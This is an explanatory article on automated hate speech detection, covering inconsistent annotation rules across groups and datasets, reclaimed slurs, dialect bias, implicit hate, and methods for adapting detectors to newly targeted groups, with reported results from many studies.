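A rude post is hateful if it attacks people for a protected characteristic. Each row below pairs a hateful example with one that shares some of its features but isn't hateful.

| Feature | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tied to a protected characteristic | "I don't trust you, because you're [group]" | "You're a [profanity] liar" |
| Generalisation to the whole group | "[group] are all thieves" | "My landlord is a [profanity] thief" |
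| Slur used as an attack | "Go home, [slur]" | "He called me a [slur] at work" |
| Dehumanisation | "[group] are vermin" | "My flatmates are [profanity] pigs" |
| Threat | "Someone should shoot [group]" | "I'll [profanity] kill you if you tell me the ending" |
| Call for exclusion | "[group] have no right to live here" | "Get the [profanity] out of my kitchen" |

A filter that looked for profanity and slurs would flag all six harmless examples and only one of the hateful ones.

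Definitions of hate speech differ on how severe an attack must be. *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* (Plaza-del-Arco, Halat and colleagues, 2021) quotes a European definition that includes insults and negative stereotypes as well as threats.

Insults aimed at one person are especially hard to judge. A racial slur refers to a race, so the word itself links the insult to a protected characteristic. But many insults for women have lost much of their literal meaning, and people also use them about men, objects or bad luck. An annotator has to decide whether the writer is attacking a woman because she is a woman or being rude to her for another reason.

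### How annotators labelled 25,000 tweets

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues created the Davidson dataset to separate hateful tweets from offensive ones (*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, 2017). They started with Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used a listed term, collected all 85.4 million of their tweets, and randomly sampled about 25,000 of the tweets that contained one.

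At least three paid online workers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neither, and the majority label was used. Their instructions defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group, or that is meant to be derogatory or to humiliate or insult its members. No word was supposed to make a tweet hateful by itself. Although every tweet contained a term from the list, the workers labelled 76% offensive and only 5% hateful.

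Davidson and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on short word sequences, grammar and sentiment. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but on hateful tweets its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of 0.51. It wrongly called about 5% of the offensive tweets hateful, and there were so many offensive tweets that more than half of its hateful labels were wrong. The final version labelled the same tweets it had trained on, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

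When they read through the results, the researchers noticed that workers tended to label racist and homophobic words hateful but words that demean women only offensive. They didn't count how often this happened, and the dataset doesn't record target groups. Many of the tweets with insults for women quoted rap lyrics or used the words in passing. The workers may have had a higher threshold for calling sexism hateful, or fewer of those tweets may have been attacks.

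Either way, the labels may explain why the BERT model trained on these tweets did much worse on HateCheck's sentences about women than on the same sentences about other groups.

Other people would have drawn the line elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues asked 293 students and staff at a university to judge 20 of the tweets, ten labelled hateful and ten offensive. When the answers were grouped by personality type, the average share of tweets called hateful was above half for 13 of the 16 types. They also had four small language models make the same judgement, and the models' answers often contradicted more than 70% of the hateful and offensive labels in the dataset. Only about 7% of those labels are "hateful", so most of the contradictions must have been offensive tweets that the models classified as hateful.

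### Why offensiveness transfers more easily

Other datasets use different rules. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six of them. Under the Waseem rules, a tweet that uses a sexist slur is hate speech. The Evalita rules count insulting women "with no other larger intention" as a type of misogyny called "discredit". Davidson's workers would probably have labelled many of the same tweets offensive. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) points out a similar conflict between two other datasets, where one labels racist and sexist remarks "insults" and the other labels them "hate speech".

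Pooling such datasets trains a detector on contradictory labels. If a pool contains 1,000 tweets that use the same insult in the same way, and only half are labelled hateful, the detector can do no better than give each tweet a 0.5 probability of being hateful.

The rules can also differ by group within one dataset. Under HatEval's guidelines, a post is hateful if it presents immigrants as competitors for government resources, or if it denies men's responsibility for the abuse of women. Neither rule has an obvious counterpart for the other group. These differences may be justified, because people attack the two groups in different ways, but they make it hard to say that both sets of labels measure the same degree of hostility.

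Fortuna and colleagues compared the labels by turning each message into a vector, averaging the vectors for each label and measuring the distances between the averages. Outside its own dataset, Davidson's "offensive" label was closest to Evalita's "misogynous" and Waseem's "sexism". Waseem's "racism" was closest to the two HatEval labels, "aggression" and "hate speech". The averages mainly reflect vocabulary, so they show that tweets labelled misogynous in one dataset use much the same language as tweets labelled merely offensive in another, but they can't prove that annotators would label the same tweet differently.

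In a second experiment, they tested how well Perspective could tell each kind of post from harmless ones. Its F1 scores were highest on toxic and offensive posts, lower on misogyny and hate speech, and lowest on racism. However, these scores aren't comparable, because a program that flagged every post would have an F1 of about 0.90 on Davidson's offensive tweets, which greatly outnumber the harmless ones, and about 0.26 on Waseem's racist tweets.

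*How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize...* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2021) is a larger study and provides better evidence. It standardised the labels of nine English datasets and compared 1,698 classifiers. Classifiers trained on posts labelled "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" worked better on other datasets than those trained on posts labelled "hate speech". The proportion of words in the test posts that were missing from the training data was also important.

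Bourgeade and colleagues explain that offensiveness often depends on particular words. Swear words are largely the same whoever the writer is attacking, so a detector can learn them from one dataset and find them in another. Hate speech also depends on whom the post attacks and why, so a detector that transfers well on offensive speech may still fail to recognise hate against a new group.

Their own results may show a side effect of Davidson's labels. They trained five models on hateful and harmless tweets from the two general datasets, leaving out those labelled offensive or abusive. The models' macro F1 ranged from 57 to 76 out of 100 on Waseem's racist tweets but only from 51 to 61 on the sexist ones, although both tests used the same harmless tweets. If annotators had put most sexist tweets in the offensive class, leaving out that class would have removed them from the training data.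 The evidence is weak because nearly all the racist tweets came from one account.

### Everyday swearing mistaken for misogyny

Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether a detector trained in one language could detect hate speech in another. Nozza took multilingual BERT, pretrained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, fine-tuned it on tweets and Facebook posts about immigrants and on tweets about women, and measured its performance with macro F1.

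| Tested on | Trained on | Hate against immigrants | Hate against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Italian | 0.777 | 0.808 |
| Italian | English | 0.590 | 0.449 |
| Italian | Spanish | 0.683 | 0.337 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.630 | 0.839 |
| Spanish | English | 0.633 | 0.546 |
| Spanish | Italian | 0.666 | 0.463 |

In detecting hate speech against immigrants, a detector trained in another language did as well in Spanish as one trained in Spanish, but lost 9 to 19 points in Italian. In detecting hate speech against women, the loss was 29 to 47 points.

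Most of the extra loss came from swearing. Italians express annoyance with phrases that combine the word for "pig" with an insult for a prostitute, and Spanish speakers use a similar insult as an exclamation. In one Italian tweet in the test set, someone swears about a broken washing machine. A detector trained without Italian examples of these phrases treated them as literal insults.

These phrases appeared in 294 of the 1,000 Italian test tweets. The detector trained on Italian classified 291 of them correctly, while the one without Italian training classified nine correctly. Of the 627 Spanish tweets with such phrases, the detector trained on Spanish classified 514 correctly, and the one without Spanish training 365. When Nozza removed the phrases from the data, the score of the detector trained on English and tested on Italian rose from 0.449 to 0.662.

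The datasets exaggerate the problem because their creators searched for tweets using keywords, including insults. In the Spanish data, 78% of tweets contain one of these words, which would be very unusual in an ordinary sample. Multilingual BERT is also an old model, pretrained on an encyclopedia. But XLM-R, which was pretrained on a huge collection of web pages, had similar trouble. Its score on Italian misogyny fell from 0.806 to 0.604 when it was trained on English instead of Italian.

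Combining the two target groups in one test hid the difference. A detector trained on English and Italian scored 0.632 on the combined Spanish data. That looks acceptable, but it averages a good result for immigrants with a poor one for women. Nozza concludes that researchers should study the groups separately. However, the training data mainly lacked harmless tweets containing local swear words, not more examples of misogyny.

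### Slurs used by the people they name

Some members of targeted groups reclaim slurs against their own group by using them with affection or pride. The same sentence can therefore be hateful from one writer and friendly from another.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied one slur each for LGBTQ people, women and Black people. They chose 100 posts containing each slur and recruited 21 annotators from the three communities. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first if the writer belonged to the group and then if the writer did not.

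The first two columns show how much annotators agreed with each other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The last two columns show the average gap between the share of annotators who would report each post and Perspective's score for identity attacks, where 0 is perfect agreement.

| Slur for | Agreement: is it derogatory? | Agreement: report a writer outside the group? | Gap, writer in the group | Gap, writer outside the group |
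|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ people | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Women | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Black people | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Perspective's scores for posts with the anti-Black slur were close to what the annotators wanted if the writer wasn't Black, but far from it if the writer was. Every post with the slur scored at least 0.40. A system that relied on these scores would therefore probably remove posts in which Black people used a word they had reclaimed.

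The writer's identity made less difference to the annotators for the slur for women, because that word has become so common in general speech. Some posts used it as a verb meaning to complain, and at least one used it to refer to a dog. The slur for gay men can also mean a cigarette in British slang, and Perspective's score for a post that used it that way was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post.

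The annotators came from networks for people who work in AI, and only six to nine judged each slur, so their views may not be typical. The posts were also limited to those an automatic detector had rated either highly toxic or not toxic at all. Still, the low agreement is a reason not to treat a few community members as representative of a whole group. More labelled posts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because readers often can't tell from the text who wrote it.

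### African American English

A related error affects people who write in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Some speakers use a respelled form of an anti-Black slur as an everyday word. Davidson and colleagues found that many of the tweets their classifier wrongly labeled hateful contained this form, often alongside an insult for women, and appeared to be ordinary conversation.

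Annotators who don't know the dialect can make the same mistake, and a detector trained on their labels may learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) cites 2019 research linking ignorance of dialects and reclaimed words to racial bias in hate speech detectors. Bourgeade and colleagues mention one response, a version of RoBERTa whose developers tried to stop it associating dialect words with toxicity.

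This error harms the people who write the posts, whatever group the posts are about. A developer who checked only how many attacks on Black people a detector caught would miss it. To find it, the developer would have to run the detector on harmless posts written in the dialect and count how many it flags.

### Hate without an offensive word

Implicit hate can look completely harmless, which is the opposite problem from offensive posts that look hateful. The hateful tweets that Davidson and colleagues' classifier labelled "neither" mostly lacked slurs and swear words. One said that anyone who wasn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had no right to be alive in the United States. The classifier could therefore miss even open hate if the usual words were absent.

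Satire and insincere politeness are even harder to detect. Fortuna and colleagues found that Perspective recognised this sort of covert aggression less well than open aggression. Kim (2025) reports that a detector often labelled hateful test sentences "clean" because it relied too much on obvious words.

These errors suggest that hateful speech shouldn't be treated as a more extreme form of offensive speech. How rude a post is and whether it attacks a group are separate questions, and a polite post can be hateful. Annotators who must choose one of three labels have to put such a post on the same scale as swearing.

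Implicit hate is also hard to judge for different reasons depending on the group. Hakimi and colleagues note that with immigrants, it is often hard to tell hostility to people from criticism of a policy. "We should admit fewer refugees" is a view about policy, while "Refugees only come here to steal" attacks a group. "You know what happens to a street when they move in" falls somewhere between, and the reader has to infer the accusation. With sexism, the difficult posts may be ones that praise women for being gentle and obedient. An annotator trained on one kind might not recognise the other.

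### Which groups annotators disagree about

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines disagreement in HateXplain, where three people labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they were split only between hateful and offensive.

Annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive often seem to have noticed the same thing but judged its seriousness differently. The annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and 58% of the pairs who disagreed had highlighted mostly the same words. Some had highlighted exactly the same ones. This suggests that careless reading wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

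A BERT model trained on the majority labels correctly classified 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Training on the share of votes for each label instead made no significant difference. The study doesn't break the results down by target group, so it can't show whether sexism is more disputed than racism.

Suvarna and colleagues compared groups using machine-written posts about eight of them. They added invented conversations to some posts and collected six ratings of every post, three from members of the group it was about and three from other people. All the annotators lived in the United States. After the researchers converted the ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to "toxic" or "not toxic", the two sets of annotators disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

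The direction of disagreement varied by group. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but they rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. For posts about Muslims, Latino people and Mexicans, outsiders' errors were more evenly split between the two directions.

The result for women seems to contradict Davidson and colleagues' observation that people take sexism less seriously. But the earlier tweets were full of insults for women, while these posts were mostly statements about groups. People may tolerate familiar gendered insults without tolerating every hostile statement about women. Attitudes could also have changed between 2017 and 2025, and a post can be toxic without being hateful.

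The choice of annotators had a modest effect on detectors. When tested against group members' labels, Llama 3.1 8B was 75.2% accurate after training on members' labels, 74.9% after training on everyone's and 72.3% after training on outsiders'. The largest difference is about 19 of the 669 test posts, so chance may explain much of it.

People and models can also differ in the kinds of hostility they detect. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) compared how many comments experts, crowd workers and ChatGPT marked as inappropriately targeting someone. Experts marked an average of about 21 comments for disability, crowd workers marked 12, and ChatGPT marked one. For race, experts marked 16, crowd workers 20 and ChatGPT 32. The totals don't show whose labels were correct, but a dataset labelled by ChatGPT would contain far more examples about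 race than about disability, even though the experts marked more for disability.

### Separate rules or separate data

Collecting more data about a group won't correct a threshold that annotators apply wrongly, so the labelling rules need fixing first. If the Davidson dataset had contained another 10,000 sexist tweets, labelled in the same way, a detector trained on it would have been even more likely to classify sexist tweets as offensive rather than hateful.

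The threshold for hate speech doesn't have to differ between groups. The same question, whether a post attacks people for a protected characteristic, can apply to all of them, but each group needs its own guidance on how to answer it. For women, the guidance should say when a common insult counts as an attack and when it is just swearing. For immigrants, it should separate hostility from views about policy, and for Black and LGBTQ people, it should cover reclaimed slurs.

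Before labelling begins, a developer can test the instructions by giving annotators the same sentences with different groups in them. If annotators label "[group] are worthless" hateful when the group is Muslims but offensive when it is women, the instructions need revising. Annotators should also record offensive language, the attack and the target group separately. Developers could then pool posts from several datasets without assuming that "offensive" means the same thing in each. Fortuna and colleagues similarly recommend clearer definitions and labels arranged in levels. Kim found that adding an explicit offensive class made a detector's behaviour clearer without making the task harder.

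Muhumuza and colleagues would replace the choice between hateful and offensive with a scale of harm, such as 1 to 5, and recruit annotators from the groups under attack. They expect a scale to reduce disagreement, but Suvarna and colleagues already used one, and agreement among annotators was still only between 0.30 and 0.47, depending on the group. Recruiting from these groups also exposes the people most affected by hate speech to more of it. Muhumuza and colleagues say the work should at least be voluntary and properly paid, with mental health support.

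Some separate data is still necessary, but much of it should consist of posts that aren't hateful, such as everyday swearing, reclaimed slurs, ordinary conversation in dialect and criticism of policies. Small amounts can help. When Nozza added a random 1% of the Italian training tweets, about 25, to the English and Spanish data, the score for detecting misogyny in Italian rose from 0.440 to 0.660.

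## Whether a detector can reach a new group without labelled examples

In early 2020, online hate against Asian people surged as people blamed them for COVID-19. The posts used new words, such as "chinavirus", but existing detectors had been trained on older posts. A platform can collect labelled examples of the new hate or try to manage without them. Adding the group to a written policy is quick, but models don't reliably apply such edits. Researchers have therefore tried domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled posts about the new group, and methods that stop a detector from relying on the names of groups it already knows.

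### Detectors from before the pandemic

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how badly older detectors performed on tweets about COVID-19. They trained one RoBERTa model on toxic Wikipedia comments and another on Founta's tweets, then tested both on two sets of COVID-19 tweets. In samples of the hateful tweets, 8% were explicit in the first set and 85% in the second, meaning that a reader who knew nothing about the pandemic could recognise the abuse. The table gives F1 on the hateful tweets, and the last row is calculated from the share of hateful tweets in each set.

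| Trained on | Mostly implicit hate | Mostly explicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Founta tweets | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Tweets from the mostly implicit set | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Nothing (flags every tweet) | 0.32 | 0.60 |

On explicit hate, the older detectors had about the same F1 as a model trained on anti-Asian tweets, although that model was better at ranking hateful tweets above harmless ones. On implicit hate, the older detectors did worse than a program that flags every tweet. The Wikipedia and Founta models missed tweets such as "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china".

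Differences in vocabulary help explain this. Nejadgholi and colleagues compared the 100 most frequent words in each dataset's abusive posts, leaving out very common words such as "the". The Wikipedia comments shared 33 words with the mostly explicit tweets, and nine of these were profane or hostile. The comments shared only 15 words with the mostly implicit tweets, all of them ordinary words such as "people" and "need".

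The datasets also used different labelling rules, which may explain part of the drop. Labels in the older datasets cover abuse in general, while those in the mostly implicit set cover hostility to East Asian people or countries.

### Group names as false signals

Detectors often learn to treat the names of groups in their training data as signs of hate, so they can miss a familiar attack when it targets an unfamiliar group. In *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024) describe how this leads detectors to flag neutral posts because they mention a certain group, and to miss real attacks on others.

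Take a simplified detector that adds up a weight for each part of a post. It starts at −2, adds 2.5 for the name of a familiar group and 1.5 for "are a disease", and adds nothing for the name of an unfamiliar group. It then converts the sum to a probability:

probability of hate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum))

| Post | Sum | Probability of hate |
|---|---|---|
| "[familiar group] are a disease" | 2.0 | 0.88 |
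| "My neighbours are [familiar group]" | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| "[unfamiliar group] are a disease" | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "My neighbours are [unfamiliar group]" | −2.0 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the harmless remark about familiar neighbours and misses the attack on the unfamiliar group. No threshold fixes both errors, because the harmless remark scores higher than the attack.

Developers can weaken the false signal by adding harmless posts that name the group, or balanced synthetic posts like those of Calabrese and colleagues. Both methods require developers to know the group in advance.

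### Learning from unlabelled posts

Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of domain adaptation on the HateXplain dataset in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*. They trained a small neural network on labelled posts about one category (race, religion or sexual orientation), then used unlabelled posts to adapt it to another.

1. Mixup blends the vectors of two posts in random proportions, along with their labels. A blend of 70% of a hateful post and 30% of a harmless one counts as 70% hateful. For unlabelled posts, the detector's own predictions stand in for labels. Training on blends discourages sudden changes of verdict between similar posts.
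2. Adversarial adaptation adds a second network, which tries to tell from a post's vector which category the post came from. Training adjusts the detector so that this network fails, while the detector still classifies the labelled posts correctly. The vectors should then keep the signs of hate and lose the signs of the category.
3. Curriculum labelling uses the detector's own verdicts as labels. The program adds the fifth of the new posts with the most confident verdicts to the training data and retrains the detector from scratch. It then repeats this with two-fifths of the posts, and so on until it has added them all.

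The table shows average macro F1 on the new category for three labels: hateful, offensive and normal.

| Training | Macro F1 on the new category |
|---|---|
| Labelled posts about another category | 0.450 |
| The same, plus copies translated into another language and back | 0.455 |
| The same, with equal numbers from each class | 0.475 |
| All of the above, plus mixup | 0.476 |
| All of the above, plus adversarial adaptation | 0.496 |
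| All of the above, plus curriculum labelling | 0.498 |

Ludwig and colleagues report relative gains of 5.8% to 10.7% over a baseline score of 0.450. Adding translated copies of the training posts and balancing the classes, which requires no posts about the new category, raises the score by 5.6%, to 0.475. Adding the unlabelled posts improved on 0.475 by almost nothing with mixup and by 4% to 5% with the other two methods.

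Whether a gap remained depends on the category. For religion and sexual orientation there was no gap to close, because the detector trained on race, the category with the most posts, already did better than those trained on the right category. For race, a detector trained on race scored 0.58. Detectors trained on religion and sexual orientation scored 0.48 and 0.42, and curriculum labelling raised them to 0.52 and 0.47. (Xi and Singh, who used versions of BERT on the same dataset, found a gap for all three categories. A small network trained from scratch may need more posts before the category matters.)

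Curriculum labelling can also reinforce a detector's mistakes. When Ludwig and colleagues used it to adapt a detector from race to religion, the detector's score fell by a point, and it treated the phrase "hate jews" as evidence against hate speech. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) similarly moved BERT between datasets and trained it on its own confident predictions, and its average AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.647.

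None of the three methods was best for every pair of categories. Without labelled posts about the new group, a developer couldn't tell which one had worked.

### Turning complaints into artificial hate speech

Another approach is to manufacture labelled examples. Sarwar and Murdock (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach*, do this in four steps:

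1. They train a tagger on labelled hateful tweets to mark words that name or insult a group.
2. The tagger collects such words from unlabelled posts of the new kind.
3. It also marks words in 800,000 negative tweets on any subject, and a program replaces the marked words with blanks.
4. The program picks 10,000 of these templates that have at least two blanks and resemble the new posts, fills the blanks at random with the collected words, and labels the results hateful. It fills another 10,000 templates that have at most one blank and labels those harmless.

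In their deliberately inoffensive example, "I hate Sundays – they are so dull" becomes "I hate bananas – they are so yucky".

The largest gain in recall came on HASOC, a set of social media posts that often mix English with Hindi. After adaptation, a character-based network found 85% of the hateful posts, up from 23%, but it flagged 82% of all posts and its AUC was 0.51, barely better than guessing. The gain was more convincing on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, where BERT's F1 rose from 0.343 to 0.369 because it raised fewer false alarms.

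In *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) retested the method on six pairs of datasets. Average macro F1 fell from 58.1 to 55.4 out of 100, and many of the artificial posts made no sense. The templates also need a group and an insult to fill their blanks, so they are badly suited to implicit hate. They would be unlikely to produce "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus", one of the tweets that older detectors missed in 2020.

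### Penalising words tied to the old data

Bose and colleagues' own method tries to make a detector rely less on words that are specific to its training data. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the labelled posts from the unlabelled new ones, which reveals the words most typical of the old data. After each pass through the training data, they also measure how much each word contributes to the hate speech detector's verdicts. Words that are both typical of the old data and influential receive a penalty in the next pass:

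total loss = classification loss + λ × sum of (influence of each penalised word)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the Waseem tweets, the penalised words included "football", "sports" and "commentary". These are similar to the topic words that Wiegand and colleagues had found strongly associated with abuse in that dataset.

Bose and colleagues compared this with penalising a fixed list of words, mainly names of groups. The table gives macro F1 out of 100.

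| Words penalised | Average of six transfers | *Learning from the Worst* to Waseem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| Fixed list | 59.9 | 70.3 |
| Words found automatically | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| Both | 60.6 | 69.5 |

The fixed list helped greatly in one transfer, from a dataset that names many groups. In the other five transfers, it added less than half a point on average, while the automatic method added about 2.4 points. Group names can therefore seriously hinder transfer, but they were not the main obstacle in most of these tests.

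The method also relies on some labels, since Bose and colleagues used about 1,000 labelled posts from each new dataset to choose settings and select the final model.

### A filter made from a group's name

Chen and colleagues' method, GetFair, uses a filter meant to remove information about the group from a post's vector before the detector classifies it. As in adversarial adaptation, a second network predicts the group from the filtered vector, and training adjusts the filter until those predictions fail.

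A separate filter for each group would be useless for a group that wasn't in the training data. GetFair instead trains a network, called a hypernetwork, that generates filters. Its input is a word embedding of the group's name, a list of 300 numbers that represents the name's meaning, and its output is the set of weights for that group's filter:

filter for group t = h(embedding of t's name)

GetFair is also trained to produce similar filters for groups whose names have similar embeddings. The filter for Hindus could then resemble those for Christians and Jews, even if no training posts were about Hindus. For a post that mentions several groups, it averages the weights of their filters.

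Chen and colleagues compared GetFair with five other methods for reducing bias between groups. They left two groups or categories out of training and tested on those, using the Measuring Hate Speech dataset and comments released by Google's Jigsaw unit.

| Left out of training | F1, GetFair | F1, best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims and white people (Jigsaw) | 0.726 | 0.685 |
| Women and Black people (Jigsaw) | 0.772 | 0.616 |
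| Religion and sexuality (Measuring Hate Speech) | 0.659 | 0.669 |
| Age and disability (Measuring Hate Speech) | 0.730 | 0.712 |

All five competing methods try to reduce bias, often with some loss of accuracy, so this comparison can't show how much GetFair would improve an ordinary detector. Chen and colleagues also found that GetFair's error rates for each group were usually close to its overall rates. But the test posts concerned the groups left out of training, so this measure mainly compares those groups with each other, not with the groups used in training.

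GetFair also needs information about which group each post mentions. In the experiments, human annotators supplied it. A platform could search for group names instead, but the search would miss posts that don't name the group, such as "they brought the virus here".

Removing information about the group may also remove evidence of hate, for example in remarks about trans people and bathrooms. In one test on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, dropping the rule that similar groups should have similar filters made GetFair less fair but raised its F1 from 0.659 to 0.671. Chen and colleagues suggest that the weaker filters let the detector use group-specific features.

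### How many labelled posts are enough

Labelled data about a new wave of hate can appear quickly. *Racism is a Virus* came out in May 2020, with tweets that two trained undergraduates had labelled as anti-Asian hate, counterspeech or neutral. *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023) reports an F1 of 0.74 for a RoBERTa model trained on about 1,830 labelled tweets on the same subject, roughly 340 of them hateful. The annotators had discarded about a third of the tweets because they disagreed on them, so ordinary posts would be harder to classify.

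Nejadgholi and colleagues used labelled tweets to update their Wikipedia detector. They looked for tweets unlike open abuse by mixing each tweet with a few explicit examples and measuring how much this weakened the detector's response. Adding 3,000 of these tweets raised F1 on the mostly implicit set from 0.27 to 0.61, with no loss on Wikipedia comments. Adding all 16,000 available tweets raised it only to 0.58. A detector trained on the 16,000 tweets alone scored 0.74, so including the Wikipedia comments lowered the score. This is good evidence for separate data when the new hate is mostly implicit, though the different labelling rules may again be part of the reason.

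Shubeli and colleagues measured a fuller learning curve. They trained BERT on one of three datasets (Davidson, HatEval or HateXplain) and adapted it to another, for six transfers in all. They gradually added human labels for randomly chosen posts from the new dataset. In a second version, BERT first learned from labels that LLaMA 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, had assigned with high confidence. The figures are average AUC.

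| Human labels | Human labels only | Human and LLaMA labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

The first 200 human labels raised AUC by 9 points, and the last 1,000 raised it by about 4. Training on LLaMA's labels alone worked slightly better than training on 1,000 human labels. Depending on the transfer, 200 to 800 human labels had to be added to the machine labels to beat the best method that used no human labels.

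This curve is encouraging, but it covers new datasets rather than new groups, and many of the groups appear in more than one of the three datasets. All three also predate LLaMA 3, which may have learned from them. They can't show how well a language model would label hate that refers to an event it has never read about.

The benefit may also disappear on posts that differ from those used for adaptation. On HatEval's official test set, which contains such posts, the combined method had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.68 after 2,000 human labels, while LLaMA scored 0.76 when classifying the posts directly.

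### Finding the posts to label

Between 40% and 50% of the posts in Shubeli and colleagues' test sets were hateful. Hate against a new group is much rarer on a real platform. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) looked for ways to find such posts without labelling huge random samples.

Active learning uses the current detector to choose which posts people label next, with the aim of learning more from the same number of labels. Silcock and Löwe tested it on hate against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of their comments. They started with 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 others. Over ten rounds, they used each strategy to choose 1,000 more comments for labelling. The table shows recall on the test comments.

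| How the program chose comments | Hate against Muslims | Hate against other religious groups |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49% | 17% |
| Those the detector was least sure about | 10% | 2% |
| Those least like the comments already labelled | 53% | 55% |

Choosing comments whose classification is uncertain is a common strategy, but here it did worse than random selection. A detector trained only on anti-Muslim hate can misclassify antisemitic comments with high confidence, so this strategy seldom selects them for people to label. The third strategy, discriminative active learning, avoids this by training a second classifier to distinguish labelled from unlabelled comments. Of the 101 new hateful comments it found, 94 attacked groups other than Muslims.

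Nejadgholi and colleagues also got poor results from choosing uncertain posts. Their detector reached an F1 of 0.54 with 4,000 uncertain posts, compared with 0.61 with 3,000 implicit ones. Shubeli and colleagues found little difference between strategies, probably because hate was common in their data and LLaMA had already labelled much of it.

Every strategy Silcock and Löwe tried produced a poor detector, with precision below 0.2, so more than four in five flags were wrong. The test set also had only 63 hateful comments about the other religious groups, and the detector was small.

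### Using language models to write or label posts

Language models can now supply much of the training data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes classifiers that were trained on labels from several language models and performed as well as classifiers trained on human labels. It also warns that models tend not to write some kinds of abuse, which could leave gaps in synthetic data about the groups targeted by that abuse.

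Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on Zhang and colleagues' machine-written posts raised its average F1 on four benchmarks from 70.7 to 78.4 out of 100. To make the posts realistic, the researchers based many of the imagined authors on hateful posts from the forum 4chan. The 4chan posts date from June 2016 to November 2019, just before the pandemic. A developer responding to a new event would have to collect newer posts or rely on information about it in the language models' training data.

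Machine labels also contain errors. LLaMA's confident labels were wrong for 7% of the Davidson posts, 24% of the HatEval posts and 35% of the HateXplain posts. Nearly all the HateXplain errors were false alarms, so a detector trained on such labels would learn to flag harmless posts.

A detector trained on enough human-labelled datasets may need very little data from a new one. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on 36 English datasets. On tweets from one of the 2018 misogyny competitions, its macro F1 was 81.0. When they left out that competition's data, the model still scored 78.4, compared with 59.8 before any fine-tuning and 74.8 after fine-tuning on that competition's data alone. However, the other 35 datasets included plenty of sexism, so the model had still trained on similar content.

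### The cost and harm of labelling

At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid, about 8 cents a label, 800 labels cost $67. But 800 posts from data like Shubeli and colleagues' would include about 330 hateful ones. If only 1% of a platform's posts were hateful towards the new group, people would have to label about 33,000 random posts to find that many, which would cost about $2,700. At 30 seconds a post, the labelling would take 275 hours, or 92 days for one person working three hours a day. Having several people judge each post would multiply the cost.

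Sarwar and Murdock developed their method partly because labelling hate speech harms the people who do it. The harm probably depends more on how many hateful posts they read than on how many posts they read in total. The 800 chosen posts and the 33,000 random ones both contain 330 hateful posts, so better selection mainly saves time and money. Machine labels can spare people much of the reading, but someone still has to check them, particularly for a group the model may not recognise as a target.

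A developer needs some human-labelled posts to test the detector, even if training uses none. With 100 hateful posts about the new group, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a failure like the one in 2020. The developer would also need harmless posts that mention the group to count false alarms.
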